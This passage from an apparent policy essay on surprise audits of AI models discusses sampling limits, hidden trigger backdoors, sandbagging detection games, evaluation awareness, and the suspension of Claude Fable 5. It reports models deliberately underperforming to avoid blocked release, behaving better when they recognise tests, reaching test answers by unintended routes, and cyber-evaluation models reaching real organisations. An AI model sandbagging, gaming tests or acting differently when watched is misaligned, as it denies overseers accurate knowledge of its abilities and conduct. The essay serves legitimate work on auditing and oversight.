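If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule from the first section gives an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the trials are independent. If an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model always treats the same question in the same way, the 300 answers contain only as much information as 30. The true failure rate among such questions could be nearly 10%.

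Two kinds of rare failure need different tests. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer at random to 1% of requests, whatever the wording. An auditor can find this by repeating a few questions many times. Or the chatbot might give a dangerous answer every time, but only to particular prompts, called triggers. Repeating prompts that aren't triggers would never reveal this, so the auditor needs to try many different prompts. The next table shows how many, if the auditor draws them at random.

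| Share of prompts that are triggers | Chance of finding one in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

For the third row, the chance of missing every trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the chance of finding at least one is 9.5%. The ten customer accounts in the earlier covert test could send a combined 20 test questions a day, so sending 30,000 would take more than four years. A product that received a million such prompts a day would receive about 100 triggers among them.

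A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. In September 2026, OpenAI described a new test, based partly on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, that measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in "0% of cases". Zero in 20 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 1,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.3%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but 14% would be alarming in a product that people use every day. To compare the two models, a reader would also need to know whether Astra's safeguards were on.

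Skilled testers find many failures faster by following up suspicious answers than by choosing prompts at random. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and can miss failures that their usual tests don't cover.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

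*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when the test prompts differ from those customers send. One of its examples is a self-driving car that is tested in little snow but owned by someone in a snowy region.

His model has a hidden switch that only triggers turn on. Its answers to every other prompt are the same as a safe model's. Triggers make up at most a share *ε* of the tester's prompts, but at least a share *δ* of customers' prompts. The tester sends *m* prompts and estimates the average harm in use, without knowing whether the model is the safe one or the one with the switch. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the average error of any such estimate must be at least

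(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

Here *L* is how much more harm a triggered answer does than an ordinary one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part of the formula, (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, is the chance that none of the *m* prompts is a trigger when each has a probability of exactly *ε* of being one. If none is, the tester sees the same answers the safe model would have given. Those answers must lead to the same estimate for both models, but their true harm differs by at least *δL*, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

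Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail for everyone who writes in a certain dialect. Messages in that dialect make up 1 in 10,000 of the auditor's prompts but 1 in 10 of the customers' prompts. If every answer to those messages is harmful and no other answer is, *L* is 1, and the true rate of harm is 10% for this chatbot and zero for a safe one. After 1,000 prompts, the formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000 prompts, the minimum falls to about 0.1 points.

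This result holds only if the auditor cannot sample from real use. If the auditor could draw prompts at random from customers' conversations, one in ten would be a trigger, and 29 prompts would give a 95% chance of finding one. A regulator might learn more from a small, anonymised sample of real prompts than from thousands of invented ones, although customers' privacy would be a serious obstacle. The sample would help only if the triggers were in the prompts themselves and not in other signs that distinguish real use from a test.

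Srivastava also considers testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Here he supposes that a random function scatters triggers among all possible prompts. When a prompt isn't a trigger, the tester learns nothing about where the triggers are, so no strategy beats guessing. The average error is then at least (*εL*/4) × (1 − *mε*). With the same *ε* and 1,000 prompts, this lower bound is only about 0.002 percentage points, because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

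Srivastava needs a secret key to make triggers rare in tests but common in use even when the tester can choose every prompt. He uses a trapdoor function, which is easy to calculate in one direction but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Whoever controls the model's use has the key and can make triggers at will. A tester without it could send prompts for years without being able to distinguish the model from a safe one. But a tester who could calculate the function in the easy direction could make a trigger at once, so the proof has to assume that no outsider can do this.

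Someone would have to build such a model deliberately, so the result applies better to sabotage than to ordinary flaws. The proofs for both kinds of tester assume that the switch has no effect on other answers. Srivastava says his results describe worst cases and do not imply that typical models contain hidden switches. The trapdoor result also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

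The work is a preprint by a single author, and parts need correction. The formula for testers who draw prompts at random uses a standard method and is easy to check. A later proof, about testers who can examine a model's internals, still contains a failed attempt at a derivation, and one of its formulas is wrong. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, 10% of prompts are triggers and every triggered answer is harmful. The formula should then give a harm rate of 100% for triggered answers, but it gives 56%.

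### What deeper access adds

Testers with access to a model's weights can train it further instead of searching for the right prompt. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured how much ability this can bring out. They used two models that colleagues had trained to perform below their ability unless the input contained a hidden password. Training each model further on a single correct solution to a task from the test brought out its full ability wherever it had been underperforming. On one set of hacking challenges, a model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

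But the password raised the same model's score by only 13 points, so the further training probably improved the model as well as unlocking it. The training also raised the scores of some models that had no hidden abilities, by about 10 points on difficult science questions in one case. On noughts and crosses, it pushed most models to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had just seen. A score after further training is therefore a better guide to what someone could get from a model than to what the model could do before the training.

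Changing the prompts was less reliable. The team tried different instructions, worked examples and Bible verses. Some prompts helped ordinary models at least as much as the two underperforming models, and different models responded to different prompts.

Further training is hardest to use on dangerous tasks, where auditors most need it. The method requires a correct solution to a task of the same kind. These are easy to find for exam questions, but testing a model on nerve agents would require a verified recipe for something similar, which few auditors could hold safely. Training on solutions to other tasks worked only when a model underperformed across many subjects, and training it simply to stop refusing had no effect. The models were also artificial, and Taylor and colleagues warn that ability hidden by a password may be easier to recover than ability withheld for other reasons.

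Training can also remove safeguards, which makes it useful for estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights. Changes to the weights or internal calculations undid the safety training of all 21 models that *TamperBench* (2026) examined. Heavy retraining can also damage a model, and one model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to a dangerous request but give a useless answer, so testers should check its ability as well as its willingness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found that lighter training, on only a few examples, gave a conservative estimate of how well a model would resist new prompt-based attacks.

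Testers can also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's activations. Taylor and colleagues built detectors called probes from the activations of models told to play honest or dishonest characters. The probes gave clearly higher scores to one of the underperforming models, but double negatives also raised their scores. The testers couldn't remove these false signals and didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

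An imperfect probe can still provide a useful estimate of the share of triggered answers if the tester knows its error rates. Suppose it flags 90% of triggered answers and 10% of the others. If it flags 18% of all answers, the estimated share of triggered answers is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. But this works only if the error rates are accurate for the model under test, and Taylor and colleagues had difficulty establishing them for models they had not seen before.

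All of this takes time. Taylor and colleagues gave their testers 240 person-hours, on top of preparation time, and the testers still did not get to try further training on the hacking challenges. Four people working for two days would have about 64 person-hours.

### Conclusions from a short surprise test

An auditor with a few customer accounts and a few days can establish that a product gives dangerous help, since one confirmed recipe is enough to prove it. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, though. One dangerous answer in 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

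A test that finds no dangerous answers supports only a narrow conclusion. The auditor could report that the product gave no usable recipe in response to 300 different questions of the kinds listed in the audit plan, sent through paid accounts between two dates. The true rate for such questions could still be as high as 1%. If customers sent 2,000 similar questions a month, up to about 20 might produce a recipe. The result is also weak evidence of what an expert could obtain by spending six hours looking for a way around the safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, unless the auditor tried that too.

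Comparing a surprise test with a scheduled one can be informative even when the absolute rate is uncertain. But the two tests need matching accounts, tools and reasoning effort, because Astra's results show that changing a setting can affect a score more than switching to a new model.

A short surprise test can't show that a model lacks an ability, but harmless questions can help narrow down why the chatbot gave no recipe. An auditor could ask it to solve difficult problems in ordinary industrial chemistry, which the filters should let through. Wrong answers wouldn't settle the question, since the auditor may have asked badly. If the answers are correct, a general lack of chemistry knowledge becomes an unlikely explanation, and the auditor has good reason to ask the developer for a version without safeguards.

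## What if the model recognises the test?

A model may infer from an auditor's questions that it is being tested, even when no booking or unusual traffic has alerted the developer. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. For example, if a chatbot receives a neatly worded request for a nerve agent recipe, with no hint of who wants it or why, it may treat the request as a test regardless of who sent it.

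A model can recognise a test from the task or from the setting, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. A request to make another AI model less inclined to protect itself is unusual in any setting. A setting can also reveal the test by looking artificial. Souly and colleagues used Petri, a program in which one AI model plays the users and tools while testing another. Without enough guidance, Petri produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results.

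A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may deliberately underperform (sandbag). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) add in *EvalDetectBench* that it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Their example of cheating is Claude Opus 4.6's work on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic later lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

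### How well models can spot a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which an AI agent uses tools.

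Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Opus 4.6 at the top, and each closed-model company's newest model beat its older ones. The scores depended partly on the researchers' choice of questions, because questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another and lower its score by up to 0.08. They also depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations. All the models compared judged replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. A ranking of models by evaluation awareness can therefore partly reflect which model's conversations the researchers collected.

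OpenAI found a much wider gap between tests and real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). When GPT-5.2 classified its own conversations, it labelled as tests 98.9–100% of those from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", made most tests recognisable. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

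Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates what it would notice unprompted, because the question itself raises the possibility. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, since a model could recognise the test and deny it.

### Stated and unstated recognition

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some write that they may be taking a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how such remarks became more common during an experimental training run that was part of developing o3. The run was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported this increase in September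 2025.

The increase doesn't seem to be limited to one training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a separate, small training run for which Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned a test. The model still mentioned tests more often by the end. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, expects the same increase at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The experimental o3 model also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

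In a UK AISI study, Souly and colleagues asked models to act as research assistants inside an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety work. The models differed widely in how often they mentioned that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI could not read its reasoning, so its result is hardly comparable with the Claude results.

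A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for unstated recognition in a model's activations, often with probes like those in the earlier work on dishonesty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds a clearer distinction in larger models. But a probe might respond to a difference in format, such as numbered answer options, even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it.

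Models may recognise a test without saying so more often than they mention it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases with its Mythos Preview model, which mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. A fall in stated awareness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises tests less often. In an OpenAI test that gave o3 the chance to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of cases at the end of the experimental run to 0.7% at the model's release, and reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the task fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

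### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that edit a model's reasoning. When researchers removed o3's remarks about being tested and let it continue, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such remarks to reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 behaved better when it was aware of the test, but it still misbehaved often. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have had several competing aims, or that some hidden awareness remained after the visible remarks were deleted.

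Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, and the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse. In passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or wondering about a test may be one way it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would also wonder about a test when dealing with real criminals. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right.

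Suppose a chatbot suspects that every request for a nerve agent recipe is a test, and refuses for that reason. It would refuse a real poisoner too, so the test result would be accurate. Souly and colleagues make the same point about any clue that comes from the task alone. Recognition misleads an auditor only when the model relies on a clue that is absent from real use, such as a fake tool.

This kind of recognition weakens the 3/*n* rule from the first section. Suppose a model never gives a recipe when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share *u* of tests. Only about *n* × *u* of *n* harmless answers are then informative, so the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers in real use becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *u*). With 300 questions, the limit is 1% if the model recognises none of them and 2% if it recognises half. If it recognises 99%, only about three answers are informative,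 so the result is almost worthless.

An undated essay, *Deployment Awareness*, argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems, and considers a model that recognises most tests but not all. By the formula above, an auditor could bring the limit back to 1% by increasing the number of questions to 30,000. This works if the model misbehaves whenever it fails to notice a test, but not if it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues say their own tests could have missed this second kind of behaviour.

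### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects the result of every black-box test. It wrote its May 2026 article with AVERI, and asks for four kinds of access:

- the model's unedited reasoning, to find stated awareness
- the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards, to bring out behaviour that safety training may have suppressed but not removed
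- the model's activations, to find unstated awareness
- any tool that the developer itself uses to suppress awareness during tests.

Outside evaluators should also get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Strong evidence supports part of this argument. A black-box tester could not have run the experiments on o3 or found the gap between 0.8% and 6.5% in Mythos Preview. But this doesn't show that awareness distorts every black-box test, since UK AISI and OpenAI have both built tests that are hard for models to distinguish from real use. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in better access.

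The main practical objection to white-box access is security. It brings more people close to a company's most valuable files, and anyone who can train a model further can remove its safeguards. Apollo replies that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. The developer would have to prepare such an environment, so using white-box access to find out whether a model recognises a test would make it harder to surprise the company. Standing access could reduce this problem if the auditor chose the day of the test.

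The methods are also unreliable. According to thezvi, suppressing awareness in Opus 4.6 made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on unstated awareness. An auditor who used the same tool might wrongly conclude that the model believed the situation was real. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could hide awareness without reducing it. For instance, training a model against a probe could teach it to avoid detection.

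### An auditing game for sandbagging

In December 2025, UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, run as a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd behaviours such as switching languages. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for the harmless ones, with evidence that a referee could follow.

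The testers lost the game. In the first phase, when they could not train the models, they judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and declared one of the two sandbaggers the only model fit for release. In the second phase, when they could train the models, they caught that sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but became less sure about the other sandbagger and finished with two of the five correct. Taylor and colleagues tried some of the methods only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

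| Method | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Implausible mistakes | Missed one sandbagger; many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Sudden rises in score | Mostly misleading |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Hints of hidden instructions | No use |
| Deception probes | Activations linked to dishonesty | Right about one sandbagger; false alarms |
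| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Activations linked to underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing (after the game) | Higher scores after adding noise to the activations | Some promise, with great effort and false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Suspicious features within the activations | Some promise; unclear whether they would have won the game |
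| Training on a correct answer from the same test | A large rise in score | The best method; some false alarms |
| Training on an answer from a different test | A rise that carries over between tests | Worked only on broad underperformance |
| Training the model not to refuse | A rise in score | No effect |

The false alarms show how much the testers' expectations influenced them. One harmless model was a copy of a small public model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The testers put the probability that the copy was sandbagging at 95%, even though they had the original for comparison, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The scoring rules may also have encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence.

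In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the testers caught one sandbagger, had moderate suspicions about the other and raised no false alarms. The final game was harder because one team was trying to deceive the other, as a dishonest developer might. Its sandbaggers also didn't plan their underperformance in writing. A model that did might be easier to catch if the tester could read its reasoning. With ten models and one team of testers, the games can't provide error rates for any method.

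Sandbagging can also appear without anyone training a model to do it. OpenAI gave o3 a set of questions after letting it learn that a high score would block its release. The finished model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of cases. In a variant where a low score would block release instead, reasoning about the test did not increase during the experimental training run. A tester might therefore get more honest results by not hinting at what will happen after a high score.

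Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the task to remove any sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it. An auditor with an ordinary account can't train the model and can only read transcripts and change prompts, two of the methods that failed.

### More realistic tests

Souly and colleagues made their tests more realistic by imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They studied the requests it sends, then gave the tested model similar tools and instructions. They compared the tests with records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code. When both contained the same kind of everyday programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best model was right 62% of the time.

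This success did not carry over to the sabotage scenarios, which models still told apart from ordinary work. They often wrote that the situation was unusually sensitive. Imitating the setting better can't remove that clue, because the auditor wants to know how the model behaves in such situations.

Realistic tests also take longer to build. Hobbhahn describes having to adapt scenarios to what a model gets wrong, such as the current date. In one test, Apollo asked OpenAI's o4-mini about its successor, but the model did not accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to redesign the whole scenario. An auditor with only a few days of access would hardly have time to do this.

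Replaying real conversations avoids much of this work. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed their data to be used this way, removed identifying information and had a newer model write the next reply. They checked for evaluation awareness by having GPT-5.2 rewrite replies in its own past conversations, where its rates of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

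The method's estimates of exact rates were less reliable. The worst estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the method was on average no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

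Outsiders can try the same approach by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. But a company could recognise public conversations as easily as a published benchmark, so the questions would not be secret.

Replay is also a poor way to find rare dangers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have a 9.5% chance of including one. Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, so an auditor would still have to write those questions, and the model might recognise them as a test.

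Monitoring a model in actual use removes the difference between test and reality, but it finds harm only after it has happened. The model may also still suspect that it is being watched. OpenAI found that about 0.03% of the replies it sampled from ChatGPT involved reasoning about how someone might be scoring or watching the model. OpenAI points out that a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching could misbehave where it believes nobody keeps records.

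### Do covert tests lower awareness?

A test through an ordinary account should remove clues from the setting, because the model gets the product's normal instructions and tools, and nothing indicates an official tester. This plausibly lowers the model's awareness of being tested, since GPT-5.2 rarely mistook real conversations for tests in the replay results. But neither OpenAI's study nor UK AISI's measured awareness in covert tests, and Li and colleagues did not compare ordinary accounts with official access.

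The questions themselves could still give the test away. Spreading them among thousands of everyday requests helps hide them from the company, which sees all the traffic, but does much less to hide them from the model, which usually has access only to the current conversation. To look natural to the model, a test question needs a believable conversation leading up to it. For example, a user might ask about a garden pest, complain that a spray didn't work and only then ask what makes some pesticides so poisonous to people. Writing hundreds of these conversations takes far longer than writing as many single questions.

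An auditor could measure how much the channel affects the model's ability to recognise a test by sending the same questions through ordinary accounts and the official channel, then comparing how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. The developer would have to supply the reasoning, but could do so after the test, so the auditor would not have to give advance notice.

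## What do surprise tests cost developers?

A test through ordinary customer accounts requires almost nothing from the developer, but deeper tests need things only the developer can supply, such as internal logs or a helpful-only version of the model. The developer can prepare these in the weeks before a scheduled audit, but has to keep them ready all year if an auditor may arrive on any day.

### What readiness requires

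Someone has to be available when the auditor calls. If the auditor could call at any hour, the developer would need a team instead of the one contact person whom Charnock and colleagues recommend, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. An authority that promised to call only during working hours would remove most of this cost and reveal little about the date.

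Developers also have to keep test access ready for a surprise test. After each major update, the developer needs a new helpful-only version of the model and has to check that the auditor's connection still reaches the right model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have no one experienced in setting up access safely, or that its experienced staff may be too busy.

Keeping documentation current takes far more work than writing it once. To be ready for a surprise audit, staff have to record every change to the filters and system prompt as they make it, whereas they can spend a week updating the records before a scheduled one.

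Checkpoints cost little to store. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, so storing 100 checkpoints at an assumed $20 per terabyte a month would cost $4,000 a month. Protecting them costs more, because each checkpoint is another copy that could be stolen.

Logs contain customers' conversations, so keeping them can deter customers. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps customer data from that model for 30 days to study attacks on its safeguards, and that this "carries real costs for us with customers".

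The cost of computing power depends on the test. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 30,000 chat questions that use 2,000 tokens each would cost $600. Long tasks are far more expensive. ARC Prize found that single runs of GPT-6 Astra cost around $20,000. A developer with no spare capacity would also have to slow its service to customers or interrupt its own research.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level of assurance, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that higher levels cost more. They treat these figures as uncertain. The AAL-1 range is a poor guide to the cost of unannounced inspections, which appear only at AAL-4.

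Most of the cost of readiness doesn't depend on how often auditors come. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year to be ready and another $200,000 to host each visit. One visit a year then costs $2.2 million, while four cost $2.8 million, or $700,000 each. Fewer visits therefore save the developer little. A company also needs logs, old checkpoints and accurate records to investigate its own incidents, so it would spend some of this money anyway.

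### Smaller developers

An audit that costs $300,000 to $600,000 would take 3–6% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 million a year, but at most 0.006% for one that sells $10 billion. A start-up with twelve employees also can't keep four of them on call for surprise tests.

An authority can reduce the burden by matching the depth of the test to the risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, or for a model that poses little systemic risk. Many small companies build products on someone else's model and have no weights to show an inspector. The auditor can test such a product through customer accounts and ask the company that trained the model any questions about it.

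A company's size is still an unreliable measure of danger. If a small developer trains a model that can help people make nerve agents, the model needs the same scrutiny as one from a large company. A public body could then supply the computing power or pay the auditor from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues want to explore other ways of paying auditors to make them more independent, and a fund could do this while also helping small developers with the costs.

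### What a hurried visit can expose

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose, but most tests don't require the developer to hand them over. Charnock and colleagues describe connections that let testers use some grey-box and white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Testers can learn valuable secrets in other ways, however. A skilled tester can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. A tester with access to the filters can learn how to get past them, and one with access to a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, could use it to plan a real cyberattack. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely but recommend technical, legal and physical safeguards.

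These safeguards are easier to skip in a hurry. If a stranger arrives with an official-looking letter and demands access within the hour, staff who fear a fine for obstruction may let the visitor in before confirming who it is, and a thief could exploit that. An authority could prevent this by giving developers a list of vetted inspectors and a phone number for checking each visit, without revealing when inspections will happen.

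| What could leak | Safeguard | Who can prepare it before the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A connection that lets inspectors run tests without copying the model | Developer |
| Trade secrets | Temporary accounts that open only the necessary records; a supervised reading room | Developer, though the inspector decides which records are necessary |
| Ways past the filters | Dividing the work so that no inspector sees everything; a log of every file opened | Both |
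| Dangerous answers | An isolated computer for storing and grading them; a date for deleting them | Auditor |

A log of what inspectors open protects the company against theft, but it also shows the company what the inspectors are looking for. A third party could hold the log until the inspection ends. The last row of the table also applies to covert tests, because an auditor who gets a working nerve agent recipe from a chatbot has created another copy of it.

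### Harm to people outside the test

In a test of hacking ability, a model attacks practice computers on a network that is meant to be closed off from the internet. If the network has an opening, the model may attack someone else's computers instead. In 2026, models in several such evaluations reached real organisations. Anthropic disclosed cases on 30 July, and UK AISI published a report on 122 runs in August. Irregular, an AI security company, ran some of the tests involved. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations for a time, which protected outsiders but also removed an independent check on the models.

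None of these appears to have been a surprise test. If testers can fail to contain a model in a scheduled test, testers in a hurry are likely to fail more often. But an auditor can surprise a developer without hurrying. It can build the closed network months ahead, rehearse with an older model and confirm that nothing outside the network is reachable, all before it chooses a date.

The auditor can't practice connecting to an unreleased model beforehand, and the model's tools and permissions may be unfamiliar. The auditor should therefore start with a harmless task, watch the network traffic, and stop the test if the model tries to leave the test environment. If there is no time for these checks, the auditor should skip the hacking tests.

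Covert tests need a stricter limit. A chatbot's web browser runs on the developer's machines with a real internet connection, which the auditor can't turn off. The auditor can ask the chatbot to find flaws in a piece of code, but shouldn't ask it to attack anything.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a private company's findings, not after a surprise test of its own. The case still shows that an authority can suddenly suspend a released model.

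On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners in cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

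On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order required a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

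### The evidence against Fable 5

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

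Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, which covers only what the report demonstrated. Someone more skilled might have got further with the same method. Officials had reason to worry about that, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that the workaround gave full access to those abilities. Anthropic denies this and says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts.

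The government gave several reasons for the export controls. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to concern that a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how. Officials also blamed the company's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details at first and had never refused to fix anything.

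The Commerce Department says it relied on more than Amazon's word. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told Congress the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that CAISI is the part of the department that assesses models. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

### The missing standard

The order had two legal grounds. One law lets the department impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. An export rule lets it require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. Neither sets a technical threshold that a developer could test its model against. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, but the government had not published a way to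 measure that level.

In a letter, four members of Congress asked which criteria and evidence the department had used and whether it had assessed other models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis and had a chance to fix the problem first.

Lawyers doubt that the export rules apply. Releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the weights or source code, so Anthropic has released no technology. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers. But with great effort, people can also reconstruct source code from an ordinary program, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner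 the program as releasing its code.

Mayer Brown adds that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June also explicitly barred mandatory licensing. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June.

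### How the suspension ended

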